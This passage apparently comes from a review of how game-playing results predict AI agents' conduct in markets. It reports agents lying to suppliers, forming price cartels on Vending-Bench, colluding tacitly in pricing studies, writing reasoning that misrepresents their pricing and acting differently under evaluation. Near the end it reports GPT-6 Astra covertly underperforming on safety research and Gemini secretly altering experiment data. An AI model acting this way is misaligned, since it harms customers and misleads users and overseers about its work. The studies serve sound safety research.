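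Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity, using examples where the prompt told the model to pretend to be honest or dishonest. The classifier then distinguished deceptive from honest play in Among Us with high accuracy. This suggests that deception in the prompted examples and deception in the game have something in common inside the model, though the classifier may have been responding partly to words such as "impostor". In both cases the deception was part of an assigned task, so the result doesn't show that unrequested deception would look the same.

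Unlike these games, *DecepEval* (2026) measures how often models deceive without an assigned role. Each of its 1,532 test cases, drawn from 28 professional settings, has a neutral version and one that adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity or a conflict. All nine frontier models tested deceived more often in the second version, including models that rarely deceived in the neutral one.

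## What the game results predict for agents at work

Companies have begun to give AI agents work in which other parties want different outcomes. Delta Air Lines, for example, has announced that generative AI helps set some of its domestic ticket prices. The game results suggest five predictions about such agents. The table shows how well each one matches evidence from outside games, most of which comes from simulated markets.

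| Prediction | Reason from the games | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Agents will bluff where it pays, without special training | Models lied readily in hidden-role games | Supported |
| Copies of similar models will make correlated choices | Repeated answers from one model in Hanabi usually recommended the same move | Mixed |
| Patient opponents will exploit agents that rarely randomise | GPT-6 Astra seldom varied its move where an equilibrium player would | Mixed |
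| Slower thinkers will lose where speed counts | Thinking models fell behind in real-time war games | Untested |
| Agents will rarely tailor deception to one target until they have memory | Models reasoned poorly about unfamiliar opponents, and aimed bluffs at particular players when they kept notes | Untested |

### Bluffing in a simulated business

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports on models running a simulated vending business. Each model starts with $500 and a machine, negotiates with suppliers by email, and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. In a second version, the Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location.

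All three models lied to suppliers. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00. Opus then told another supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched the fake price. In a different run, Opus multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's price list. Grok 4.7 asked one wholesaler to lower a price from $2.55 to $2.45, then told a second supplier that the first already charged $2.45.

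These are bluffs much like those in poker, because the buyer claims a stronger position than it has. They are unlikely to be memory slips, because Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose.

Lying wasn't necessary for success. GPT-6 Astra made the most money, an average of $15,515, and never lied by this definition. GPT-6 Sol did lie and came second with $14,428, while Opus 5.5 made only $9,235. The models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show how lying affects earnings. DecepEval's comparison of neutral and pressured test cases is better evidence that models deceive more when they benefit from it.

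The evidence therefore supports the prediction, but conduct varies a lot between versions of a model. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games, while its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Models also bluff about the cartels. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it.

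These tests can't show whether the models learned such tactics from descriptions of human haggling or from later training that rewarded results. They also don't show whether longer reasoning makes an agent bluff more, because they compare different models.

### Two sellers who can't talk

The vending agents could agree on prices by email. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether models would keep prices high without exchanging messages. Two copies of GPT-4 each ran a firm for 300 periods. In every period, they set their prices at the same time, then each saw both prices and its own sales and profit. They weren't told how sales depended on price or that the rival was a computer. Each copy could see the history of the last 100 periods and wrote down plans and insights for itself to read in the next period.

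The two products are similar but not identical, so the cheaper one doesn't take the whole market. A unit costs 1 to make. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm's sales are

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1],

and its profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁. Working through the formula gives these profits per period:

| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
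|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

The competitive price, 1.47, is the Nash equilibrium of a single period. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92. A firm that cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.66 gains 7 immediately, but if the cut drives both firms down to the competitive price, it loses about 11 in every later period. High prices can therefore last without any agreement, as long as each firm expects a cut to start a price war.

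Fish and colleagues tested two prompts, running each 21 times. Both told the model to maximise long-run profit and explore different strategies. One added that it should not undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. With the undercutting prompt, prices in the last 50 periods averaged 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. With the profitability prompt, prices were clearly higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the maximum. Neither prompt suggested cooperating with the rival, so a merchant could choose between them without realising that the choice affects how much customers pay.

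A third prompt told the model to prefer profit sooner rather than later, which should favor a quick price cut. It had almost no effect on prices, which averaged 1.685. The model's plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often as with the undercutting prompt, perhaps because any mention of the future made the model consider it.

To test whether such plans affect prices, the researchers reset the runs to an early period and replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model's next price rose by 0.04 on average, while a sentence about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. So the plans do affect prices, but the immediate effect is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

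The sellers also responded to each other's prices. With the profitability prompt, a price change of 1 by one seller was followed in the next period by a change of about 0.10 in the same direction by the other. With the undercutting prompt, the other seller's change was 0.02. This is consistent with sellers rewarding price increases and mildly punishing cuts.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, using the profitability prompt. Its prices averaged 1.79, with a median of 1.72. Profit averaged 27.2 per firm, 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. So a newer reasoning model still keeps prices high, although GPT-4 came closer to monopoly profits with the same prompt. We can't tell from this comparison whether reasoning strengthens or weakens the tendency, because the researchers tested GPT-5.2 at only one effort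 setting and also updated the memory system.

### Do copies of a model move together?

Two copies of GPT-4 might keep prices high because they make decisions in similar ways, or because any two patient sellers would. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* by varying the sellers. Each agent ran on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with instructions to maximise profit over either a long horizon (a "patient" agent) or a short one.

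| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient copies | 22% |
| Three patient copies | 36% |
| Four patient copies | 11% |
| Five patient copies | 3% |
| A larger and a smaller version, both patient | 21% |
| One patient copy and one short-sighted copy | 10% |
| Two copies, one with less market data | 7% |
| A patient copy and a trial-and-error learning program | 2–8% |

Two copies of the same model kept prices high, and so did two models of different sizes, with the smaller following the larger. Differences in goals or information weakened this effect. Adding enough sellers also weakened it, so a market full of copies doesn't necessarily become a cartel.

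Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, mixed models from four companies in markets with four sellers and no messages. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 periods. Lee measured collusion as

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 in a competitive market and 1 under a monopoly. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.79 and four copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 0.72, compared with 0.24 for DeepSeek's model. GPT-5 nano's markets showed no collusive profit, because its prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled. How much a group of copies colludes thus depends heavily on which model it is.

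Taken together, Lee's mixed markets didn't differ significantly from those with a single model, though they should have been much more competitive if similarity were essential to collusion. Only the market with four different models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. All the models ran with reasoning at its lowest setting, so they evidently didn't need long reasoning to keep prices high.

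The way a company sets up its agent can matter as much as the model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a harsher market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that chose one price per period and saw their rivals' past prices still kept prices high. When two agents instead chose a set of probabilities over prices every 25 periods and saw only summaries of past results, they moved towards the competitive price.

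Agents can also push each other's prices too low. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), a test in a simulated marketplace, sellers undercut each other until they charged less than their goods cost. A habit that agents share can therefore lead to either a price war or a cartel.

Evidence from live markets is scarce. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. That software predates language-model agents. A survey of trading agents, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), notes that few studies have observed agents trading together in a live market.

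The evidence is mixed for the prediction that copies of a model make correlated choices. Copies share tendencies, but different models can also keep prices high together, and enough copies may compete prices down. These studies measure prices and profits, which also depend on how sellers react to one another. A more direct test would put copies in the same situation in separate markets and check whether their choices agree more often than those of unrelated models.

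Reading the agents' reasoning may not reveal the problem. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models in markets with two or three sellers. The most collusive model openly stated that it intended to cooperate, but its written reasoning misrepresented how it set its prices. The model whose reasoning described its pricing most accurately also charged more than the competitive price. Asking a model in advance is no safeguard either. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 through ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it said it wouldn't.

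### Exploiting a predictable seller

Sellers can exploit a predictable competitor, just as card players can exploit an opponent who never varies their play. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini set the highest prices and the other models settled a few cents below it. Once prices were stable, Gemini cut its own price in response to only about one in five new undercuts. It earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, although its high prices allowed them to charge high prices too.

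Rivals have a strong incentive to undercut such a seller. In that market, if three sellers hold the monopoly price of 2.05 and the fourth drops to 1.50, the fourth's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 per period, and the others' profits fall to 0.08 each. Similarly, when Fish and colleagues gave two copies of GPT-4 different prompts, the copy with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more than the copy with the profitability prompt.

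Bichler and colleagues' mixed markets come closest to showing an agent learning to exploit another. One agent set a single price each period, often a high one. The other gave probabilities for a range of prices, and software used them to draw one at random. The second agent couldn't see the first agent's prices, but it learned from its own profits how low its prices had to be to win customers. The first agent sometimes cut its price briefly to win customers back. Both could keep their prices above cost.

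None of these experiments tests whether randomising would have protected the predictable seller. Randomising might even have hurt the seller, because stable prices help sellers avoid a price war. GPT-5 nano's prices never settled in Lee's markets, and it earned the least of the four models. But its prices were also too high, so unpredictability may not have caused its low earnings. In a market, as in Hanabi, a player can gain from being predictable if the others have a reason to cooperate.

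People have exploited a real AI shopkeeper by persuading it, without studying its patterns. In Project Vend, an Anthropic experiment, a version of Claude ran a small office shop, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Random pricing wouldn't fix this weakness.

The prediction is therefore mixed. Predictable sellers lose profit to their rivals, but nobody has shown that a patient opponent can exploit the lack of randomness itself, or that adding randomness would help.

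### Thinking time in a market

The simulated pricing markets wait for every seller to choose before moving on, so a slow model is not penalized, and the prediction about speed remains untested outside games. A proper test would vary one model's thinking budget in a market where prices and stock change while the agents think, just as conditions change in the real-time war games.

Bichler and colleagues report that language models beat rivals that learn more slowly. Standard programs that learn only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle near the competitive price, and language models could undercut them profitably in the meantime. Most of this advantage disappeared against programs that also used the rival's prices to calculate what every other price would have earned. A language model might adapt in fewer periods but take longer over each decision,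 so the result doesn't bear directly on thinking time.

Slow sellers might not lose the way slow war-game players do. Lee cites research by Brown and MacKay in which prices rose for all sellers when some could change their prices faster than others. The slower sellers may still lose customers, but they aren't necessarily worse off than if everyone were equally fast.

Long reasoning also costs money, which may rule it out for cheap goods before speed becomes a problem. To limit this cost, Bichler and colleagues' set-up with probabilities needs only one model call every 25 periods. On Vending-Bench, a year with GPT-6 Astra cost $810 in fees, compared with $104 for GPT-6 Sol. If the simulated dollars were real, subtracting each model's fees would cut Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381.

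### Deception aimed at one target

Most of the lies on Vending-Bench would have worked on almost any supplier. A buyer can invent a cheaper quote without knowing what the supplier believes or fears. The business agents could keep notes, but they didn't always use them to tailor their deception. Grok 4.7, for example, used its notes to record a general policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

An agent can also deceive many people at once without modelling any of them. *Agent Bazaar* includes a fraud in which one agent poses as many sellers, with listings that look different but offer the same bad deal. Understanding individuals better could make an agent's deception more effective, but lacking that skill does little to protect people from this kind of fraud.

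Some evidence suggests that agents make plans aimed at a particular rival. Claude Fable 5 planned to turn one competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices, but the plan relied on controlling supplies, not on exploiting a false belief. By replacing agents' plans, Fish and colleagues showed that what an agent has stored can change how it acts, but those plans were about price wars in general.

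The prediction that memory would make tailored deception more common is untested. None of these studies measured whether agents successfully deceive a partner more often when they have a record of that partner's past behaviour than in a matched condition without it. The poker players that kept notes make the prediction plausible, but their descriptions of opponents weren't reliably accurate.

### Deceiving users and developers

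An agent that is honest with suppliers and competitors may still mislead its users and developers, who rely on it to work for them. GPT-6 Astra never lied on Vending-Bench, but in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that it completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with about 16% in matched tasks presented as capabilities research. Astra did the worse work without telling anyone, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work.

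Researchers found similar behaviour in an experimental case study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment and secretly replaced numbers that the experiment depended on with zeros. It let the run appear successful and disclosed the change only when someone asked directly. Several other models also made changes without permission but disclosed them.

A poker or Werewolf score could not have predicted either case. Lying when a game calls for it doesn't show a willingness to deceive users, and this role-play objection also applies to business simulations. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.8 considered whether fixing prices might get it reported, and reasoned that "Price coordination via messaging is allowed in this sim". In a real business, it might have refused, or it might have found another excuse for fixing prices.

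An agent that plays badly or honestly in a game may still deceive elsewhere. It can hide a change to a file even if it can't keep up a false story through an hour of questioning. It can also behave better when it recognises a test. Shi and colleagues cite research in which frontier models changed their behaviour when they recognised an evaluation, and reasoning models recognised evaluations 16% more often than other models.

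Even when a model has clearly misled its user, there are several possible causes. Shi and colleagues give the example of a model that falsely tells someone that strong evidence supports taking a supplement for anxiety. The model may make the same claim because it lacks the facts, because it has learned to agree with users, or because it is trying to keep the person engaged, and only the last of these is strategic deception.
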